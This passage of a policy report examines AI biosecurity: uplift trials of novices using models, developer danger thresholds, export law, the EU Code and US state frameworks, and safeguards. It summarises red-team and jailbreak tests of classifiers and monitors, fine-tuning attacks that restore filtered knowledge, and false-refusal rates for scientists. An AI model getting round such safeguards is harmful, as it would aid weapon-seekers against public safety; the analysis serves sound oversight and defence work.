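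Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure, which many summaries repeat, is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in accuracy. Starting from the 5 per cent that novices scored without models:

odds without models = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053

odds with models = 4.16 × 0.053 = 0.219

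accuracy with models = 0.219 / 1.219 = 18 per cent

Novices were about three and a half times as accurate with models as without them. Zhang and colleagues report their accuracy with models as just over 17 per cent, so they still got most answers wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices' score rose from 5.1 to 27.7 per cent, above the experts' 22.2 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, who had ample time while the experts had at most half an hour per question. Experts still outscored novices on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5 per cent against 25.3 per cent. Models working alone scored 49.2 per cent on that test, so the novices were evidently failing to get, or to accept, the best answers available.

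On one long virology task, the novices did slightly better without models, scoring 58.2 per cent against 53.4 with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source, which helps a beginner more than a trained researcher. The task is weak evidence either way, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

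The results on six of the eight benchmarks came from only ten people. Each answered many questions, but a few unusually able or careless individuals could still have affected the outcome. Participants also knew when they had access to a model, which may have changed how hard they tried. Almost 90 per cent of those with models gave no indication that safeguards had caused them difficulty. This is worrying, though it is weaker evidence than if they had said they had no difficulty.

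The largest limitation is that nobody did any laboratory work. A person who chooses the right answer to a question about a failed experiment may be unable to carry out the experiment.

### A trial in a working laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested that directly. The few earlier laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants. In their trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

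The five tasks used harmless materials to simulate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a statement of each task's goal, but no instructions. They had to work out a method and choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group. This is close to the comparison the American state laws call for in their exception for public information.

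The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the model group completed all three, compared with five in the internet group.

4 / 77 = 5.2 per cent

5 / 76 = 6.6 per cent

difference = −1.4 percentage points

With so few successes, the usual textbook formula for the uncertainty is unreliable. Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method, which starts from a separate 95 per cent interval for each group. These intervals are 2.0 to 12.6 per cent with models and 2.8 to 14.5 per cent without. The method then combines the distances between each observed rate and the ends of its interval:

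lower limit = −1.4 − √((5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²) = −9.9 points

upper limit = −1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) = 6.9 points

The result is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of nearly ten percentage points to a gain of nearly seven. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6 per cent, a gain of 6.9 points would roughly double it, to 13.5 per cent. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The upper end is well above two because the internet group's true rate may have been lower than 6.6 per cent, which would make the same gain a larger multiple.

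### What the trial could have missed

"No significant difference" means that chance alone could easily have produced a gap as large as the one observed. It also suggests that the models had no effect only if the trial had enough power, meaning a high enough probability of detecting a real effect of a given size.

The organisers expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks, and recruited enough people for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and only nine people in the whole trial completed them. Hong and colleagues later calculated that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

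The trial had a nearly two-in-three chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to 12.3 per cent. It had about a one-in-four chance of missing a tripling, which would have raised the rate to 17.4 per cent. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 440 people per group, almost six times as many as took part, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

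The trial was still informative about large effects. The organisers had planned for a gain of 21.6 points, far above the upper limit of 6.9. Outside forecasters also predicted too large a gain. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues give their predictions as 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the model group, which implies a gain of 15 points. The trial team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, is suitably modest, claiming only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

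The results for individual tasks are less discouraging for the models:

| Task | Model group minus internet group, in percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | +4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | +6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |
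| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |

Every interval includes zero, but the model group did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5 per cent. They added this analysis post hoc because completion rates were so low. Researchers have more room to choose a method that gives an interesting answer when they analyse data post hoc, so the estimate is a good reason for a further trial but weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

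The model group also got further before failing. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group had completed 21 of them. Its members also succeeded about six days sooner on the cell-growing task. An attacker has no reason to stop after eight weeks, so partial progress may matter more outside the trial.

### Why the models did not help more

This is partly because the models were often wrong. Hong and colleagues analysed the chat transcripts and found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, the task on which the model group did best. But the models frequently made mistakes when analysing sequences and recommending supplies for DNA assembly. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to request the right ones.

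Some participants used the models poorly. All 153 participants had only four hours of training, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so simply encouraging people to ask more questions might not have helped much.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people pick up tacit knowledge better by watching than by reading. The model group's confidence in its assistants fell during the trial, while the internet group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

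Better models would give fewer wrong answers and might need less skilful prompting. They would help less with a person's lack of manual skill, although clearer instructions and better image analysis could help there too. The trial can't separate the effects of wrong answers, prompting and manual skill well enough to predict how much a better model would improve the result.

The trial also omitted difficulties that an attacker would face. Participants did not set up a laboratory, buy materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker might have more time, more practice with AI, or software that connects several tools. One of the trial's organisers acknowledges in METR's note that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

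### Why a 2025 result dates quickly

The trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. METR counts four new frontier models released during the trial, and when the results came out in February 2026, all the models tested were at least six months old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the findings as a worst-case estimate.

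Developers have since improved their models' scientific knowledge and their ability to work as agents. If wrong advice was the main obstacle in 2025, newer models could be much more helpful in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026, so the size of the change is uncertain. The 2025 trial therefore does not show that current chatbots are harmless, though some gains on benchmarks may not have carried over to the laboratory.

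The internet group's result will stay useful for longer because it gives future trials an estimate of how many beginners can do this sort of work without AI, which experts disagreed about before the trial. METR proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. It considers skilled staff a tighter constraint than money, since this trial needed a team of four for more than a year.

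METR's schedule assumes that developers can correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers helps weapon-makers more than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards. But it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so it needs the evidence before release.

### The developers' own findings

Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. They publish the evidence in system cards, documents that accompany new models and describe how the developer tested them.

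Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, and the people helped might be a moderately funded team with expert members. The two thresholds roughly match Sandbrink's distinction between lowering barriers to misuse and raising the ceiling of harm.

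Anthropic's evidence on beginners goes back to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. In a trial that involved planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people with only the internet scored about 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored about 63 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe such trials as a factor in Anthropic's decision to give the model a stricter safety classification, but note that company studies of this kind had only around eight to ten participants. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it did not claim to have proved this.

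By June 2026 the company was more definite. It judged that Mythos 5 met the test for CB-1 but not for CB-2. In the system card, it acknowledged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if there were no safeguards. This is consistent with its CB-2 judgement if the help falls short of enabling a new kind of catastrophe, but outsiders would find this difficult to verify. A trial with beginners can't test the claim. According to METR, a trial with experts would be much harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. CB-2, which covers the greater potential harm, therefore depends more on judgement and less on measurement than CB-1.

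OpenAI labels a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the baseline in 2021 prevents a company from arguing that its model adds nothing because earlier chatbots already gave the same help. The "Critical" label covers, among other things, enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat.

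OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, and did the same with GPT-5 the following month. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm and was acting as a precaution. The label is therefore partly a decision about how to handle uncertainty, and citing it as an experimental result would be wrong. The classification still triggers stronger safeguards.

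Outsiders take part in much of this testing. Bloomfield and colleagues report that developers work with the consultancies Deloitte and Nemesys Insights and the British government's AI institute, among others. But SecureBio, which evaluates models itself, points out that access varies between developers, that developers often decide what evaluators may test, and that no rule requires developers to act on the results. The developer also sets the threshold and makes the final judgement. An outside test of one part of a model's ability does not independently confirm that the model is below CB-2 or belongs in OpenAI's High category.

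### How export controls may obstruct testing

Thorough testing can produce the kind of information that governments restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that American companies may break export law by evaluating their models, even if the evaluation takes place entirely in the United States. They describe the rules as of December 2025.

Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled information to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An American evaluator who discusses a model's answer with a Canadian colleague in the same San Francisco office may need a licence. Many leading biosecurity specialists are foreign nationals, so a company that restricted the work to Americans would lose some of the best testers.

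Two sets of regulations may apply. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technical information about producing listed pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and the information needed to make them. Both exempt information that is already public, but a company's confidential test results generally don't qualify. A model's answer that combines public facts in a new way may not qualify either.

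The Commerce Department's rules are easier to satisfy than the State Department's. Commerce requires no licence to export certain biological technology to members of the Australia Group, which would cover many foreign evaluators. State requires authorisation for nearly every transfer to a foreign person, and its exemptions for close allies exclude biological agents.

A licence from either department can take a month or more, while developers may have only weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Each department can grant authorisation for several years, so a company with a stable team could do much of the paperwork in advance. That would help less if an unexpected result required a specialist not named in the licence.

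Commerce Department regulations also forbid Americans, anywhere in the world, to provide a service that they know may "assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A researcher who gets a model to describe such work in order to fix the problem is plainly not trying to build a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think the prohibition shouldn't apply, but they worry that without explicit guidance, cautious researchers will avoid the most revealing tests.

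It is unclear how often the law has stopped a test. Bloomfield and colleagues cite no prosecutions and no cases of a company abandoning an evaluation. Their best evidence is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. OpenAI has an interest in lighter regulation, but the request suggests that the problem is more than theoretical.

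Bloomfield and colleagues recommend official guidance and narrow exemptions from export law for genuine safety evaluations. Organisations using the exemptions would screen their staff, keep records and submit to periodic audits, and could share information only with people from low-risk countries. This seems better than exempting AI companies from export law altogether, because a developer may be responsible for an unlicensed export if its public model passes controlled information to a foreign user, which gives it a reason to test.

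## What developers must do when a model may be dangerous

A worrying test result has legal consequences only if a rule requires the developer to act on it. The European Union has a detailed procedure that ends with a decision on whether the model can go on the market. California and New York instead require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own procedure, and Illinois will do the same from 2028. Under both approaches, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

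### The legal standing of the European Code

The binding European rule is Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Union's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. It requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It does not specify test scores or list safeguards.

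The 40-page Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details developers' duties. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote it assuming only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

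Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

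Signing the Code is therefore voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still evaluate its models, reduce the risks, and persuade the Commission that its own method is good enough. A company that signs gets a more predictable way to show compliance but no immunity, because under the Code adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Still, the Commission would probably find it awkward to punish a company for following a procedure that the Commission had endorsed.

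The Commission could go further by approving a code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity throughout the EU under Article 56 (European Union, 2024). The Commission still describes the Code as a voluntary tool on its page.

### From notification to test results

All four laws cover the version of the 400-billion-parameter model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. In this example, its American developer has signed the Code and wants to sell access to the model in Europe through a chatbot.

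According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that it will. It then has four weeks to approve a Safety and Security Framework, and must do so at least two weeks before release. The framework describes how the company will assess risks, the risk levels it recognises and the safeguards each level would require. It must also include an estimate of when the company's models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy.

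Next the developer identifies the risks. It has some freedom to decide which risks are systemic, but the Code specifies four that every signatory must consider: CBRN, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks. It includes both "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" and significantly increasing a weapon's potential impact, so it covers help for experts as well as novices. The Code does not define "significantly".

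For each risk, the developer writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about. One might involve a graduate student with access to a laboratory and a chatbot, and another an expert team whose agent operates biological design software. The Code lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. These choices affect the testing, because testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios. Testers must also give the model tools like those its users will have. If the developer writes no scenario about the expert team, it may never test whether the model could help such a team.

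Evaluations must be at least "state of the art". The Code gives question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples, and also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected results. Evaluators need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. The Code suggests that 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. An uplift trial like the one in Massachusetts would take more than a month, so a developer on that schedule has to rely on quicker tests.

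Independent outside evaluators must take part, with two exceptions. The first applies if the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, although it must then allow for the added uncertainty. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and must have no materially different risk scenario. The reference model must either have been through the whole procedure or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. A model from before the Code may never have been assessed under these rules, but the Code disqualifies any reference model if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

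The developer then estimates the probability and severity of harm. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number or a verbal rating such as "moderate". Allowing verbal ratings is probably realistic, because there are no past AI-enabled attacks from which to calculate a rate, and an exact percentage would mostly be guesswork.

### Where the developer draws the line

For CBRN risks, the developer must compare its results with measurable risk tiers that it has defined in terms of what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are thresholds of roughly this kind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. The Code requires the company to make that decision but does not specify an acceptable level.

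A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that beginners with only the internet average 20 points out of 100 on a planning exercise, and beginners who also have the model average 34. One company starts its dangerous tier at twice the internet score, and another starts it at three times. Both subtract a safety margin of 10 points:

first company: 2 × 20 − 10 = 30, and 34 is above 30

second company: 3 × 20 − 10 = 50, and 34 is below 50

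Only the first company must treat the model as dangerous, although the evidence is identical. Both companies' tiers are measurable and based on capability. The second company would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, but neither the company nor the Office could look up the correct multiple anywhere.

Developers must include a safety margin, though they again decide its size. The margin must account for tests that do not reveal a model's full ability, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that do not work as intended.

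CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies fix their criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust their risk tolerance just before deciding on a release. However, a signatory may update its framework if it records what it changed and why, and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. A company could therefore raise its threshold after a bad result, but it would have to leave a written record, which might well deter a company that expected the regulator to read it.

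The strongest part of the Code is its rule that a developer may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. The developer can withhold the model, restrict access or add safeguards, and must then repeat the risk identification, analysis and decision. Most capable models that reach the market after such a finding will do so because of added safeguards, so the decision depends on how well those safeguards work. The Code requires them to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" but sets no minimum level of robustness.

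Finally, the developer puts its reasoning into a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be. It compares the risks with and without safeguards, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so officials can see some of the raw data behind the scores.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released. The developer normally sends it by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full version can arrive up to 15 business days after release, with an interim version in the meantime. The developer must update the report if something undermines its reasoning, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable. For its most capable models, it must generally send an update every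 six months.

### Published frameworks in the American states

California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, but has no equivalent sequence of steps. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must also explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model.

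Under the State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable to a civil penalty, which makes the company's policy legally binding. The big AI companies had already published safety policies of this kind voluntarily, but they could previously depart from them without breaking this law.

Under California's SB 53, whether the company can lawfully release the example model depends on what its framework promises. If the framework says the company won't release a model in a certain tier without a particular safeguard, a release without that safeguard breaks the law, but if it promises only appropriate measures, the same release may be lawful. SB 53 therefore gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because a company that commits to exact figures takes on more legal risk than a competitor that doesn't.

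Customers, journalists and rival companies can compare published frameworks, and an evasive one may look bad. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. But a developer can change its framework whenever it likes. It must publish a material change within 30 days with a justification, but the statute does not require the justification to be good. A weaker rule could therefore be in force for a month before anyone outside the developer knows about it.

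New York's original RAISE Act set a firmer rule, prohibiting a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendments replaced this prohibition with framework requirements copied from California. The prohibition would have been hard to apply because a court would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable, but it would have left the final decision to someone other than the developer.

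| | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger threshold | The developer | The developer |
| Rules for the threshold | Measurable, based on capabilities, with a safety margin | The developer must describe how it defines and assesses it |
| If the risk is too high | The developer may not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
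| Minimum level of protection | "Appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" | None in figures; the developer describes its approach |
| What the regulator sees | Unredacted framework and Model Report | Published documents and summaries of risks from internal use |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework and a report on each new model, with permitted redactions |

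A company can use much of the same paperwork in both places. METR (2025) has published a template framework, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, with blank sections for companies to complete. METR cautions that the template is not necessarily its ideal framework.

There is a decent argument for letting developers set the threshold, because they know their models best and the measurements are changing so quickly that a score written into law in 2024 would be useless by now. But a company that has spent a fortune on a model is badly placed to judge how much risk everyone else should bear for its sake. The Code deals with this conflict somewhat better than the state laws, because it requires the company to reach a conclusion and defend it to an official who can see the evidence. It would be better still if regulators published a minimum threshold for weapons risk and revised it every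 year, leaving companies free to be stricter.

### The main safeguards

The Code lists types of safeguard but does not require any particular one. Developers usually combine several, since each works at a different stage of a model's life cycle.

The earliest measure is to filter the training data, removing selected documents so that the model never learns their contents. The developer has to choose the subjects carefully, because a crude filter would also remove a lot of ordinary microbiology.

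Later, in refusal training, the developer gives the model examples of dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. Ideally, the model still answers harmless questions on related subjects. This training teaches the model to withhold dangerous knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place.

Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller language models, that check what users send and what the main model produces. They can stop an answer before it reaches the user. A company that discovers a weakness in a classifier can retrain it in days without changing the main model.

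Account monitoring looks for patterns over a longer period. Any one message from the bird-flu researcher in Anthropic's misuse report might have looked like routine science. A reviewer who sees the whole history can judge better, and can suspend the account or ask the user for an explanation. The company therefore has to keep and examine some private conversations, including those of scientists with unpublished work.

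Weight security prevents someone from stealing the trained parameters and running the model without the company's controls. The Code's measures include encryption, background checks on staff, and a register of every device that stores the weights. Signatories must also name the attackers they intend to keep out, including insiders and "non-state external threats", which the Code defines as the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service would have far more money, but the developer must plan for one only if it decides that such a service is among the "other expected threat actors".

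### Evidence that the safeguards work

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without what the company calls constitutional classifiers, on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get past its safeguards. The prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent of the time with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

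Cunningham and colleagues described a cheaper successor in January 2026. It refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, which is 500 conversations in every million. The rate for ordinary users is clearly low, but an average over all users hides who gets the refusals. If one conversation in 200 concerned advanced biology, and all the refusals fell on those conversations, the rate for biologists would be much higher:

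0.05 per cent / 0.5 per cent = 10 per cent

The one-in-200 figure is only an illustration, and some of the refusals will have been correct. A developer that wants to show that its safeguards do not hinder scientific work should publish the refusal rate for scientists' requests.

OpenAI reported a test of a different monitor with its o3 model in April 2025. Red-teamers had spent about a thousand hours producing 309 conversations that they judged unsafe, and the monitor would have missed four of them:

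(309 − 4) / 309 = 98.7 per cent

The calculation used a fixed set of conversations, so it does not show how the monitor would perform against people who adapt to it. Determined users can sometimes defeat any of these safeguards. In a public test of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got through every stage.

These figures come from the companies that built the safeguards, and they describe systems from 2025 and early 2026 that the companies have since changed. They can't be used to rank the two companies, because Anthropic's 4.4 per cent is the share of artificial prompts that succeeded, while OpenAI's 98.7 per cent is the share of human-made conversations that its monitor caught.

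It is hard to judge from a safeguard's detection rate whether a model is safe. A weapon project would require a long series of correct answers, so a safeguard that blocks most dangerous requests might frustrate an attacker even if it misses a few. But a single answer that gets through might be the crucial one. Neither the Code nor the state laws set a minimum detection rate, and the published evidence would not support a precise one. Regulators could at least ask companies to report missed attacks and false refusals in the same way, on a shared set of private tests.

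### Vetted access for researchers

A classifier that applies the same rules to everyone has to be either too strict for vaccine researchers or too lenient for strangers. Vetted access avoids this problem by having the company check who a user is, where they work and what they need before lifting some of the restrictions for that user. The Code lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard, and encourages targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities.

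OpenAI set up such a programme in 2025, giving selected customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of GPT-5. These programmes suit large institutions that have compliance staff and are known to the company. A small laboratory in a poorer country may do equally valuable work but find that much harder to prove.

Vetting is also weakest against trusted insiders. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters would have passed almost any check of identity and employment. Vetted users therefore still need some monitoring, and the company should give them only the access their project requires. Laboratories treat dangerous pathogens this way, and there is no obvious reason to treat a model that can give expert advice on them very differently.

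### Open-weight models

Nearly all of these measures depend on the developer keeping the model on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, people can run copies themselves, and the developer can no longer check their requests, suspend their accounts or ask who they are. Refusal training stays with the model, but anyone who downloads the model can alter it. The Code lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the responses to unacceptable risk, but a recall has little effect on copies that other people already hold.

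Publishing a model openly lets outside scientists study it closely, hospitals run it without sending patient data to another company, and researchers work without depending on a vendor's decision about what they may ask. But a developer cannot take back a model once it is published, which is the case for caution.

According to the European Commission, the AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from several documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk, in which case every obligation applies. The Act does not forbid them to publish the weights. Under the Code, they must consider how the model is released when choosing safeguards, and those safeguards should withstand attempts to retrain the model. The Code also suggests holding back the weights at first.

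Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have all published leading open-weight models, are not on the European Commission's list of signatories. Article 55 still applies to any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market, and they must show by other means that they comply. Under California's SB 53, publishing the weights of a frontier model counts as deployment, because the definition includes making a model available for modification or copying. The developer must therefore publish a transparency report, but the law requires no special test for an open release.

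Since access controls stop working once a model's weights are released, what the model has learned matters much more. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether a developer could make an open-weight model safer by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further.

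The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, lasting more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the main training. The filtering had no observed effect on unrelated abilities and used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. This is promising because earlier methods of protecting open models had often failed after a few dozen steps.

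However, a model of 6.9 billion parameters is small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data. The researchers tested knowledge with written questions, which are an imperfect measure of how much a model would help someone in practice. They also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information from outside, for instance through a search tool. Filtering should therefore reduce risk more in a chatbot that answers from memory than in an agent that can look things up.

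Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month. Its filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing on questions about CBRN weapons, with little effect on other subjects. This left the model far from total ignorance, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the filter and the data.

Labelling is a particular weakness, because a filter will miss some dangerous documents among billions. In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues proposed a method that tolerates such mistakes. During training, they steered the knowledge they wanted to remove into a chosen part of the model, then deleted that part. They tested this by removing biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did when a standard method had removed it from a finished model. Whether this works at the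 scale of a frontier model is still unknown.

Developers can also test the worst case before they release a model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and compared it with other models. It did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold, and was at most slightly more capable than the best existing open-weight models. OpenAI cited these results in its decision to release the models. This is a better test than measuring only the unmodified model, because people may alter the model after release.

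The comparison with existing open models needs care. It is a sensible measure of marginal risk for a single release, but small steps add up. If each of five releases gave beginners 10 per cent more help than the one before, the total increase would be much larger:

1.1^5 = 1.61, or 61 per cent more help

Each of the five developers could truthfully say that its model had changed little. A fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's definition of High, avoids this problem.

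The European Commission's Code has the same problem in its security rules. It exempts a model from them if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download, since there is little point in guarding a model when a thief could get a better one for free. But the exemption refers to capabilities in general, and a model that is worse than an open one at mathematics and programming could still be better at virology. The release of one powerful open model could therefore remove the security duty from many closed models, including some whose theft would still matter. The Commission could fix this by comparing models separately for each risk.

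## Who checks compliance, and where the rules are only voluntary

A developer that sets its own danger threshold and chooses its own safeguards may also be the only party that knows whether it has kept its promises. The European Union and the American states try to correct this with incident reports, published documents, whistleblower protections, audits and fines. Most of these tools are harder to use for biological risk, because the evidence outsiders need to check a company's claims can also help an attacker. In much of the rest of the world, and at the federal level in the United States, checking depends on agreements that companies can decline.

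### Incident reports and fines

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a signatory has between 2 and 15 days to report an incident, depending on severity. It must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the shortest deadline as two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and the longest as 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten days for a death.

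California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

| | EU | California | New York (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
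| Who receives the report | The AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The fines differ far more than the deadlines. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion:

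EU maximum = 0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

California maximum = $1 million per violation

The European penalty of 3 per cent of turnover exceeds the fixed sum of €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. California's attorney general could allege several violations at once, but a leading developer would probably worry more about the publicity than the money.

A short reporting deadline achieves less for biological harm than it would for a cyberattack, because it is counted from when the developer learns of the incident. People infected in an attack may not fall ill for days or weeks, doctors may at first take the outbreak for a natural one, and investigators may need years to find the person responsible. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to settle publicly on a suspect. If the sender had used a chatbot, its developer might not have learned this until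 2008, and a report filed then could still have met the deadline.

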